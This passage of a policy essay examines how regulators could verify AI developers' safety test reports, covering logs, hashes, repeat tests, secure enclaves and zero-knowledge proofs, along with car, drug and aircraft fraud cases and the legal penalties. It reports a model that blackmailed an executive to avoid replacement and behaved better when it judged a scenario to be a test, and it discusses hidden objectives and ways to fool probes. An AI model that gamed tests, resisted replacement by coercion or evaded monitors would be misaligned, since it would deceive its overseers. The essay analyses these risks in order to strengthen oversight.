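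SB 53 probably does not require developers to keep such logs. It requires them to keep redacted material for five years, but only material redacted from documents they published to comply with the law. A company that publishes the 20 percent score but blacks out the names of the hacking tools must keep the names, but not the transcripts, because they were never in the document. The rule also doesn't cover the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, since the company sends those to the state without publishing them. In AGORA's text of the law, the sections on transparency and incident reporting contain no separate duty to keep raw test records.

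A company that puts its transcripts in an appendix and redacts them must keep them for five years, while one that leaves them out may delete them the next day, unless its own framework or another law requires otherwise. This gives companies a reason to leave transcripts out. Storage costs hardly justify deleting them, since transcripts totalling 100 million tokens take up roughly 400 megabytes as text. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, take up 2 terabytes, which fits on one commercial hard disk. Storing old weights gives thieves another target, so a law could let the company keep them offline on its own premises.

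### Fixing the record with a hash

A regulator who receives a log two years after a test also needs to know whether anyone has edited it. A cryptographic hash function can reveal edits. It turns a file of any size into a short string, often of 64 characters. Changing a single model weight or word in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same string. The company could deposit the string with a state office on the day of the test and keep the file secret. If the regulator later demands the file, anyone who has it can recompute the hash and compare it with the deposited string.

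A short file needs extra protection because an outsider can guess its contents. If a company hashed only the words "score: 20 percent", an outsider could hash the same phrase with every whole-number percentage from 0 to 100 and see which hash matched. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the file before hashing it and reveal that number only when the regulator opens the file.

A hash proves only that a file has not changed since the deposit, so a company that invents its results before depositing them passes the check. But the company would have to invent the whole record at once, before knowing what an auditor or a whistleblower would later reveal.

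Hashes can also expose selective reporting if the company deposits them before each test as well as after it. The state could require a hash of the test plan, including the number of attempts and the scoring program, before each official run. A company that ran ten tests and published only the best would then have ten hashes on file. It could still run the test privately beforehand, and only chip records or a witness would reveal that.

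A hash of the weights also shows when an audit should expire. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically once a key assumption behind them no longer holds. If the hash of the model in service differs from the hash of the audited model, the weights have changed. The change may be harmless, such as compression that makes the model cheaper to run. Schnabl and colleagues propose compressing the model inside secure hardware, which then certifies that the new version came from the old one.

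### Repeating a sample of the tests

A regulator can test a published score more directly by running the test again. Nobody has the staff to repeat everything, but a random sample is often enough. If a company invented 5 percent of its reported results, each randomly chosen result has a 95 percent chance of being genuine. The chance that a sample of n contains at least one invented result is therefore

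1 − 0.95^n.

For 20 repeats this is about 64 percent. The regulator needs 59 repeats to reach 95 percent.

These figures assume that every result is equally likely to be false. That is probably wrong, because a company gains little by inventing a score on a test that matters little. Suppose a company published 200 results and invented ten, all among the 40 that determine which safeguards the model needs. If the regulator repeated 20 tests chosen at random from all 200, it would have a 66 percent chance of including an invented result, but repeating just ten chosen from the 40 would raise that chance to 96 percent. The regulator should still repeat a few of the other 160, so that the company cannot predict which results will go unchecked.

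The arithmetic also assumes that a repeat reveals a false result with certainty. In practice scores vary by chance. Suppose a company reported that its model succeeded on 10 of 100 items, and the regulator finds 22 successes on another 100 items of the same difficulty. The combined success rate is 16 percent, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.16 × 0.84 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.052.

The difference of 0.12 is about 2.3 standard errors (z ≈ 2.3). If the true success rate were the same in both tests, a gap at least this large in the incriminating direction would appear about once in 100 repeats. That is good grounds for an inquiry but not proof of fraud, particularly if the regulator has repeated many tests. A regulator who repeated 59 honestly reported tests would have about a 45 percent chance of finding at least one gap of this size.

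With 400 items in each test, the same rates of 10 and 22 percent would give z ≈ 4.6. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 100,000 repeats. The regulator could then rule out luck, but not an honest mistake or a difference in method.

Tests of the same model often give different results. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran the same tests on the same Llama model. According to NIST, the three teams had to document choices such as the randomness and maximum length of the model's answers so that they could discuss how differences in method affected the results. Even identical settings may not give identical answers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that a model's arithmetic involves rounding, so the result can change with the order in which a chip adds numbers or the number of requests it handles together (the batch size). One changed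 token can then change everything after it. A regulator who wants an exact match therefore needs the developer to record its hardware, software versions and batch sizes along with the questions and answers.

A law that relies on repeat tests should specify what happens when a repeat test doesn't match the reported result. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay about verification between parties that distrust each other, recommends measuring a system's false alarm rate before using it. It also recommends that both sides agree in advance to disclose more in steps, until they can determine whether the cause was technical error or malice. An AI developer might first disclose the test settings, then the raw outputs, and then the test staff's messages.

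The regulator should test the model on questions the company has never seen. If the score falls sharply on new questions of equal difficulty, the company may have trained the model on the old ones. But a regulator who sends secret questions through the company's ordinary interface reveals them to the company, because they arrive on its computers as plain text. The company could promise not to store them, but the regulator would have to trust that promise, and the test was supposed to replace such trust. The regulator could ask for a copy of the weights instead, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received unprotected frontier weights for this purpose.

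### Tests inside secure hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, can avoid this problem. It is a protected area of a chip whose memory is encrypted with a temporary key, so even the computer's owner cannot read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate for it. The chip uses this key to sign a hash of all the software it has loaded. Anyone can check the signature and compare the hash with the hash of the program they expected.

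Schnabl and colleagues designed an audit around these features. The auditor and the regulator first agree on the test program and the questions. The auditor then encrypts both and sends them to the enclave, and the developer sends the encrypted model. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result, with a signed statement that contains the hashes of the model, the program and the questions. Anyone can look up the statement in a public log. A customer could later check that a model served from another enclave has the same hash as the one that passed.

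The first prototype ran a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit in the enclave of an ordinary processor. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor without the enclave, and $0.12 on a GPU, so the secure test cost about 48 times as much as running the model the normal way, on a GPU. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the processor without the enclave to the GPU.) Speed was a greater problem than cost. At 1.84 tokens a second, a test of 10 million tokens would have taken about two months in one enclave, compared with 14 hours on the GPU.

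Newer chips extend the protection to the GPU and have removed most of this slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. A model with 229 billion parameters ran about 1.5 percent slower on four GPUs and about 3 percent slower on eight. Bad software configuration raised the loss to between 30 and 40 percent. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and they measured only the slowdown, not whether the protection withstands an attack.

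Google has tried double-blind testing on one of its commercial models, a Gemini Flash Lite model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced tests in which Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. The questions came from a private safety benchmark and from Singapore's AI Safety Institute. An earlier trial in 2024, involving Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute, used only five questions and GPT-2, an obsolete model.

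The pilot also had to deal with secret software. The developer's program for running the model may be a trade secret, but evaluators will not trust an enclave running a program they cannot read, because that program might leak their questions. Trask and colleagues explain that the developer can black out the sensitive parts of the program if the enclave restricts those parts to a published list of basic operations, none of which can send data outside.

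An enclave changes whom the regulator must trust, but it does not remove the need for trust. Its protection fails if the chip maker's keys leak or if the chip maker colludes with the computer's owner. In the pilot, Google owned the model and also ran the cloud service that hosted the enclave. A regulator investigating a possible fraud would want a site that the developer does not control, because enclaves have limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the machine. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 specialists, lists this weakness and adds that current enclaves do not suit the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. The eight-chip machine that Asad and Grunseid used has about 1.5 terabytes of usable GPU memory. Larger models would need several machines, and the study did not measure the overhead of protecting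 the traffic between them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the checker does not need to trust the chip maker. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, much like a hash. When the model produces an answer, the developer's software expresses every step of the calculation as equations and produces a file showing that they all hold. The checker tests the equations at random points. If any step were wrong, the check would almost certainly fail. The checker learns that the answer came from the committed weights, but nothing else about them.

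These proofs were very slow until recently. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for one proof with zkLLM, a 2024 system, on a 7-billion-parameter model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), another earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of a 400-billion-parameter model.

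In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which handles about 110 tokens a second for the same large model on a single H100 chip. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve takes about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in 17 seconds.

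That would be impractical for a company that had to prove every answer it sold, but it is practical for a safety test. At 110 tokens a second, a thousand questions that each fill a 1,024-token window would take one chip about 2.6 hours. The proofs' limited coverage is a greater obstacle. FlashProve cannot handle more than 1,024 tokens at a time, while a model breaking into a network may need hundreds of thousands. It also proves the answers of a special version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic and no random sampling. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from the ordinary version matched the provable version's top choices at every token. A failed match would therefore not show that a developer had switched models.

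Sable, a system that Solberg published the same month, proves whole replies, including random sampling, in contexts of up to 16,384 tokens. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, so a thousand questions of that length would cost $64. But Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so it mainly suits models whose weights are already public. Its whole-number version of one model also predicted ordinary text somewhat less well, so a developer would have to serve that version or accept that the proof covers a slightly different model than the one it serves.

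Another method needs less computation but gives less certainty. The developer commits to a record of every intermediate value in a calculation, and the checker asks to see a few of those values, chosen at random along paths from the output back to the input. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports that the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds for the 7-billion-parameter model. A single check can miss a false calculation, but the risk of discovery grows as a developer cheats on more answers. The method therefore suits a regulator who can impose a serious penalty after one proven lie.

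| Tool | What it can establish | What the regulator must still trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained logs | What the developer recorded at the time | That nobody invented or edited the record | Storage |
| Hashes | That a file has not changed since its deposit | That the file was true when the developer deposited it | Almost nothing |
| Repeat tests on secret items | Whether the model again scores about the same | That the developer supplied the released model and did not copy the questions | Computing and expert staff |
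| Trusted execution environment | That a specific model, test and scoring program gave the result | The chip maker and the physical security of the machine | 1 to 3 percent of speed on new chips, if well configured |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That committed weights produced an output | The mathematics and the checking software | About 70 to 95 times the normal GPU time |

A state could adopt the first three now, since they need no new technology. Enclaves are ready for question-and-answer tests of models that fit on one machine. They would be most useful where the regulator's questions are dangerous, as in biology, because the regulator could test a model without giving the developer the questions.

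### Genuine results that mislead

None of these tools can show whether a test was good. An enclave will certify a low score even if the company got it by limiting its model's attempts, so the signed result should also include that limit.

A genuine result can also be misleading, because some models recognise tests and behave differently in them. In 2025 Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere placed models in a fictional company where an executive was about to replace them. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs where it treated the situation as real in its written reasoning, but in only 6.5 percent of those where it treated the situation as a test. The researchers did not assign those beliefs at random, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. Still, a regulator who saw only the second group of runs would have greatly underestimated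 the danger. Repeating the test in an enclave would not have helped, since the model could recognise it there too.

A model's internal activity may help show whether a reported test result is real. A linear probe is a simple program that learns to predict something from this activity, such as whether an answer is deceptive. In a 2025 experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. But deception may be rare in ordinary use. If one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, a probe that caught 97 percent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest answers would raise about ten false alarms for every real one. A regulator could use the probe to choose which answers to examine, but could not rely on it to convict anyone.

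### Can tests of behaviour support what the laws demand?

Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (May 2026) that better evidence about test scores would leave a deeper problem unsolved. Their argument has four premises.

After examining 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, they conclude that governments increasingly expect evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape control and has only limited ability to cause a catastrophe. They also start from the premise that evaluators mostly observe what a model does when they give it a task, and seldom see the internal activity that produces this behavior.

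The argument depends mostly on the third premise. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same test record as a model that never had one, so even a thousand clean tests cannot distinguish the two, however honestly the developer reports them. Seth and Sankarapu hold that methods for examining a model's internals could help tell them apart, but that these methods are immature and independent evaluators rarely get the access needed to use them.

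They conclude that laws should stop treating good behaviour in tests as proof that a model lacks a hidden property. They also propose a trial in which a developer makes a narrow claim, for example that its model refuses to help with biological weapons. An independent evaluator would check that claim inside an enclave against three kinds of internal evidence: a probe, an experiment that disables parts of the model, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. The evaluator would publish the result even if the check failed.

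The best reply, at least for California, is that SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework and summarise the results, not to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. Logs, hashes and repeat tests can verify a claim such as "We ran this test and the model scored 20 percent". Seth and Sankarapu partly concede this, accepting that many of these laws may deliberately require a sound process rather than a guaranteed outcome. Their claim that SB 53 has no civil penalties is wrong and makes the law look weaker than it is.

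Defenders of testing add that regulators seldom have certainty in any field. Aviation authorities, for example, approve aircraft based on tests and structured safety arguments showing that failure is improbable. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how aircraft fail and that physics limits what aircraft can do, while neither is yet true of frontier AI. An aircraft also does not perform better because it is being inspected. Their answer is convincing for hidden objectives. It is weaker for ordinary abilities, where they agree that behavioural tests often work well, and where a tester can at least allow more attempts and see whether the score rises.

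Seth and Sankarapu's remedy is open to a similar objection, because a developer could train a model to produce the internal pattern that a probe looks for without making the model any safer. They call this kind of false reassurance the strongest objection to their proposal, and hope that three independent lines of evidence will be harder to fake than one. They also admit that some of the checks are not yet practical on the largest models.

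The argument is therefore a weak objection to a law against false reports of tests, but it does limit what a company can honestly claim from test results. A developer that published the sentence "our model has no hidden objectives" with only behavioural tests to support it would be claiming more than such tests can show.

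## How faked safety tests were caught in other industries

Regulators of cars, medicines and aircraft also depend on evidence from manufacturers. Volkswagen, the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy and Boeing gave American regulators false or incomplete evidence. Volkswagen, Boeing and a Ranbaxy subsidiary later admitted this to prosecutors, so the record of what happened and how it was discovered is unusually good.

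### Volkswagen

New cars in the United States must keep their emissions of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases, below a legal limit. The standard test uses a dynamometer, a set of rollers on which the car follows a published pattern of speeds. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for stricter American limits in 2006. They concluded that they could not meet the limits with a car that enough people would buy, so they wrote software that recognised the published pattern. The car met the limit during a test, but on the road the software cut back the emission controls and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

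In 2012 parts of some Volkswagen cars began to fail, and engineers suspected that the test mode was straining the exhaust system. Prosecutors allege that the engineers explained the software to two managers, who encouraged them to keep hiding it. In 2014 the engineers made the software better at recognising a test by having it read the steering wheel angle. Volkswagen installed the change in cars already on the road and told customers and regulators that the update would fix durability and emissions problems.

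Outsiders exposed the fraud by measuring emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned the study, and West Virginia University published it in March 2014, about five years after the cars went on sale. Some Volkswagen cars emitted far more on the road than on the rollers, but a mechanical fault could have explained the difference. California's Air Resources Board and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then tested the cars themselves and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. For more than 18 months, the company's employees answered with data and presentations that pointed to innocent technical problems.

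In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice for destroying documents, and to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. Settlements in 2016 over the cars and their pollution had already come to $15.7 billion, for a total of $20 billion. A grand jury indicted six executives and employees. The authorities had arrested one in Miami and believed the other five were in Germany. Volkswagen also had to start testing its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had been used to catch it.

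### Ranbaxy

To show that a medicine keeps its strength until its expiry date, a drug maker stores samples under set conditions and tests them at fixed intervals, often months apart. In 2012 the Justice Department's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories* announced that Ranbaxy had backdated tests and submitted results for samples that did not exist. Its American subsidiary pleaded guilty in May 2013. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty* says that staff ran some tests on the same day, or within days of each other, although the company reported them as months apart. Staff also kept samples in a refrigerator, according to Law360's *Takeaways From Largest Drug Safety Settlement* (2013), and cold usually slows the deterioration that the tests are meant to measure.

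Ranbaxy admitted that outside consultants it had hired found violations of manufacturing rules at its plants in 2003 and 2005, Law360 reports. According to Dinesh Thakur's lawyer, however, the government's original source was Thakur, a former executive who had first raised the matter inside the company (Tucker (2013), in *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty*). Thakur sued Ranbaxy in 2007.

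Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visited Ranbaxy in 2006 and 2008 (Florence, Luce and colleagues, 2013, *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement*). In February 2009 the FDA (2009) announced that the company's plant at Paonta Sahib had falsified data and test results in drug applications. The announcement came about six years after the consultants' first warning and four years before the guilty plea.

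The $500 million settlement consisted of $150 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and $350 million for civil claims (HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013)). Thakur received about $48.6 million of it. The subsidiary, rather than any manager, pleaded guilty. Prosecutors did not allege that any patient was harmed, according to CBS News' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty*, so they obtained a record settlement without having to link the false data to an injury.

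### When one false result discredits the others

When the FDA finds an invented result, its Application Integrity Policy guides what it does about the results it has not checked. The policy dates from 1991, when the FDA investigated generic drug makers for bribery and false data and found wider patterns of fraud in their applications.

The policy applies when an applicant subverts a review, for instance by making an untrue statement about a material fact. Even a pattern of careless errors can trigger it. The FDA then identifies which of the applicant's submissions it can no longer trust and stops its scientific review of them. For Ranbaxy, it stopped reviewing every application that contained data from Paonta Sahib. The company could withdraw those applications or submit them to a "validity assessment", a check of whether the underlying data are sound (FDAnews' *Ranbaxy Compliance Issues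 Lead FDA to Halt Application Reviews*). In effect, this shifted the burden of proof to Ranbaxy, which had to show that its results were genuine. In 2012 the government sought a court order that went further, requiring Ranbaxy to have outside experts audit the affected applications and to withdraw any that contained false data.

The FDA can apply the policy to part of a company, and at Ranbaxy it covered only one plant. The FDA rarely uses it. The FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List*, last revised in December 2021, names only 11 firms, and the agency believes five of them have gone out of business. Of the five firms added since 2004, only Ranbaxy is still on the list. The other four were removed after 18 months to ten years.

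The FDA also makes exceptions for valuable products. Pink Sheet, a trade publication, quotes a letter in which the agency said it would generally not suspend its review of an innovative drug with a medically important advantage. The sanction therefore falls mainly on makers of generic drugs, whose products patients can often get from another company.

### Boeing

Boeing's offence was withholding information, not faking a test. Before American airlines could fly the 737 MAX, one group of officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide whether the aircraft was airworthy, and another had to decide how much training to require for pilots of the older 737. Boeing wanted the second group to require no more than "Level B" training, which a pilot could complete on a tablet in a few hours. A stricter level would have required training in full-flight simulators and made the aircraft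 less attractive to airlines.

The dispute concerned MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. In June 2015 Boeing told the training officials that MCAS could activate only during a sharp high-speed turn, far outside normal passenger flight. Boeing then extended MCAS to nearly the whole speed range, including takeoff and landing speeds. It told the airworthiness officials about the change but not the training officials, who provisionally approved Level B training in August 2016.

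That November, one of Boeing's technical pilots noticed the change in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". In the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), Boeing admitted that the two pilots then deliberately hid the change from the training group. They also had the group delete MCAS from its report, so manuals and training materials did not mention it.

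By 2016 the FAA had also delegated 87 percent of the certification work to Boeing's own engineers, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The agency first reserved the MCAS review for itself but handed final approval back to Boeing late in the process (Insurance Journal, 2020). It also relied on Boeing to point out significant changes, and Boeing did not flag MCAS (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the Boeing staff working on the FAA's behalf were not independent enough of the company.

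On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The training group learned only after the crash how widely MCAS could activate. One of the two technical pilots told the FAA that he had not known either. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, and the United States grounded the aircraft three days later. Whistleblowers began contacting the Senate Commerce Committee that April.

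In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States but agreed to defer the prosecution. Boeing agreed to pay $2.51 billion, including $1.77 billion to compensate airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. The fine was only $243.6 million, the same amount Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training, according to its own estimate of the training's cost.

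According to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the department found in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December. In May 2025, under President Trump, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea and signed a non-prosecution agreement. Boeing agreed to pay another $243.6 million fine, pay the families $444.5 million, and spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality.

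O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but that he had no authority to reject it, according to Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). An appeals court turned down the families' challenges in March 2026 and refused to rehear the case in May. Payments from the new victims' fund were then due to begin, according to AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*.

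Boeing therefore has no conviction for the deception it admitted. Prosecutors defended the 2025 agreement by arguing that a jury might have acquitted the company (WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026)). They had reason to worry, because in March 2022 a jury had acquitted a former chief technical pilot of deceiving the FAA. The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, calls the 2021 agreement a "sweetheart" deal that the Justice Department hid from the families (Reason's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026)).

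### Who exposed the false evidence

| | Volkswagen | Ranbaxy | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator relied on | Emissions tests on rollers | Drug tests reported in applications | Boeing's description of MCAS |
| What was wrong with it | Software recognised the test and changed how the car ran | Backdated tests and results without samples | Staff hid a major change |
| Who exposed it | University researchers | A former executive, then FDA inspectors | Nobody until the first crash |
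| How long it took | About 5 years from first sales to the road study, then 18 months of evasion | About 6 years from the consultants' first warning to the FDA's announcement | 23 months from the pilots' discovery to the crash |
| What the company agreed to pay or spend | About $20 billion | $500 million | About $3.7 billion, including $487 million in fines |
| Result for the company | Guilty plea | Guilty plea by a subsidiary | Charge dismissed |
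| Individuals | Six indicted; one under arrest in January 2017 | The plea covered no individual | One pilot tried and acquitted |

In all three cases, people inside the company knew the truth long before the regulator did. The false evidence protected something of obvious commercial value, such as access to a market or a cheaper training requirement. The deception also continued after the first doubts arose. Volkswagen invented technical explanations, and a Boeing pilot misled the FAA again after 189 people had died.

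Routine paperwork review exposed none of the three cases, but this is limited evidence against it because famous frauds are mostly the ones that got past routine checks. If an examiner spots a false figure within a month, the application may be rejected without anyone hearing about it. Frauds that nobody has discovered are also missing, so these cases show some of the ways false evidence can come to light, but not how often each way works.

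Regulators still had to investigate after the first tip. The West Virginia study raised suspicions about Volkswagen, which regulators pursued with their own tests and questions. Thakur's information was more useful because FDA inspectors could enter the plants. An AI regulator would similarly need enough power to investigate tips and gather proof.

### What carries over to AI

Volkswagen's fraud is the closest parallel, because a model that behaves better when it detects a test, as Claude Opus 4 appeared to in the blackmail experiment, produces the same kind of misleading result as a Volkswagen diesel. Volkswagen's engineers designed their software to cheat, but a model can acquire such behaviour in training without anyone intending it, so an investigator might find a misleading result even though nobody had lied.

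Volkswagen's software depended on a published test pattern, which ordinary driving did not match. AI testers can make their tests similarly hard to recognize by using unpublished questions that resemble ordinary work, and by testing through customer accounts that the developer cannot link to them. Researchers can already do much of this with released models. However, customer accounts only give access to a model with its safeguards on, so testers learn little about what it could do without them. Outsiders have no access to models that the company uses only internally.

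AI also lacks an agreed quantity to measure. Nitrogen oxide emissions can be physically measured and have a legal limit, yet Volkswagen disputed a very large discrepancy for 18 months. If an outsider fails to reproduce an AI developer's score, the developer can more plausibly blame chance or a difference in method. A regulator would need a rule that puts the burden on the developer, as the FDA's policy does. For example, if an outside result exceeded the reported one by a set margin, the developer would have 30 days to reproduce its own score in front of an inspector.

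A deadline matters even more for AI because models change quickly. A car sold in 2012 was probably still on the road in 2014, when the West Virginia study appeared. A developer that replaced its model every four months could stall for 18 months, and by then it would have replaced the model four times.

However, an inspector can rerun a test on a stored copy of a model, but could not go back and test a Ranbaxy pill when it was three months old. AI results are therefore easier to recheck than the evidence in any of these three cases, if the developer has kept the weights and test logs. Volkswagen destroyed documents, which shows why a duty to keep records needs its own penalty.

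Boeing's technical pilot apparently described MCAS honestly at first, but his description became misleading when the design changed. An AI developer could likewise report accurately that its model failed a hacking test, then discover a month later that the model passes with better tools. SB 53 exempts statements that were honest and reasonable, and does not expressly require a company to correct one that it later learns is wrong. A duty to correct safety statements within a few days would close this gap and give prosecutors a clear date after which failing to correct a statement would be an offence.

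Boeing also told one group of officials about the change but not the other. A frontier developer reports to California and to the AI Office in Brussels, and SB 53 does not mention sharing incident reports with foreign governments. If the authorities could compare reports, a developer would find it harder to give them different accounts.

The case for protecting insiders applies to AI with little change, but SB 53's whistleblower protections would not have covered the key people at Ranbaxy. The law excludes former employees like Thakur and contractors like the consultants who found the problems in 2003.

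The FDA's policy is harder to copy. It works because a company cannot sell a new drug without approval, so suspending a review costs it money. California, New York and Illinois do not approve models, so they have no review to suspend. Legislators could instead require that, after one proven falsification, an independent evaluator repeat every safety test run by the same team or with the same test software, at the developer's expense. The order should also cover the developer's other models, as the FDA's action covered every application with data from Paonta Sahib. A government might hesitate to block a valuable model, as the FDA hesitates over important drugs, but it would have less reason to avoid ordering new tests.

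## Legal routes for investigating and punishing a false safety statement

Volkswagen, Ranbaxy and Boeing faced general laws against fraud or false statements as well as the rules of their own industries. A frontier developer that reported a safety test it never ran would be in a similar position. State attorneys general, the European Commission and several federal agencies might each have a case against it, but they differ widely in how they can obtain evidence and how much they can make a company pay. The maximum penalty for a single violation ranges from $2,500 under California's general law on business practices to 3 percent of worldwide turnover under the EU's AI Act.

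### Penalties under the state frontier laws

Section 22757.15 of the California Business and Professions Code (2025), the penalty clause of SB 53, sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. It applies to a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement that SB 53 forbids, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to follow its own framework. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

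The clause does not define a violation. Suppose a company's framework promises a hacking test, and the company publishes a score without running the test. The attorney general could claim three violations, with a total penalty of up to $3 million: the false statement, a transparency report that does not summarise real results, and the breach of the framework. The company would argue that it committed only one violation.

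New York's current provision, General Business Law *§ 1427. Violations* (2026), allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each subsequent one from 1 January 2027. Illinois has the same maximums, according to Latham & Watkins. Published accounts of New York's penalties conflict because the March 2026 amendment cut the maximums by 90%. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the old maximums as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and an online copy of New York General Business Law *§ 1422* still contains the superseded text.

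The word "subsequent" is ambiguous. If it means any violation after the first, the invented hacking score could cost $7 million in New York. If it means a violation that follows an earlier court judgment, the limit would be $3 million, as in California. The amendment also dropped the attorney general's option to seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, and § 1427 provides only for monetary remedies. The state could still try to get an injunction under New York's Executive Law, which allows them against repeated or persistent fraud.

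SB 53 prohibits all frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause covers only large ones. A frontier start-up with $100 million in revenue that invented its score on a biological weapons test would violate SB 53 but face no penalty under it. New York's penalty clause also covers only large developers.

California's attorney general could instead sue the start-up under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful business practices and so lets a plaintiff rely on a breach of another statute. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026) explains that California already enforces its law on disclosing AI training data this way, because that law has no penalty clause. The start-up could object that lawmakers deliberately spared small developers. But SB 53's penalty clause has no wording that makes it the only remedy, so the attorney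 general's argument seems stronger. The maximum penalty would fall from $1 million to $2,500 per violation.

To get a developer's records, the attorney general has to use the general power of California's department heads to subpoena documents during an investigation, because the penalty clause gives the office no special power to inspect them. If a company refuses or sends very little, the attorney general must ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and the two sides may argue for months over its scope.

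### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission has much stronger powers. Its AI Office began enforcing the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later, but the powers over models took effect on schedule. Four articles of the Act set them out:

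- Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to hand over its documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance.
- Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
- Under Article 93, the Commission can order the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
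- Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The percentage exceeds the fixed sum once a company's turnover passes €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million.

Article 101 of the EU AI Act covers developers that intentionally or negligently break their duties, refuse access to a model, ignore a request for information, or answer one with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The rule on answers matters because the Act, unlike SB 53, has no general ban on false public statements. If the AI Office doubts a published score, it can demand the raw results. A developer that sends invented logs commits a new offence, and the Commission can punish it without proving who invented the original score. Refusing to answer is also an offence,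 whereas under SB 53 a developer that says nothing has made no false statement.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and warn of the possible fines.

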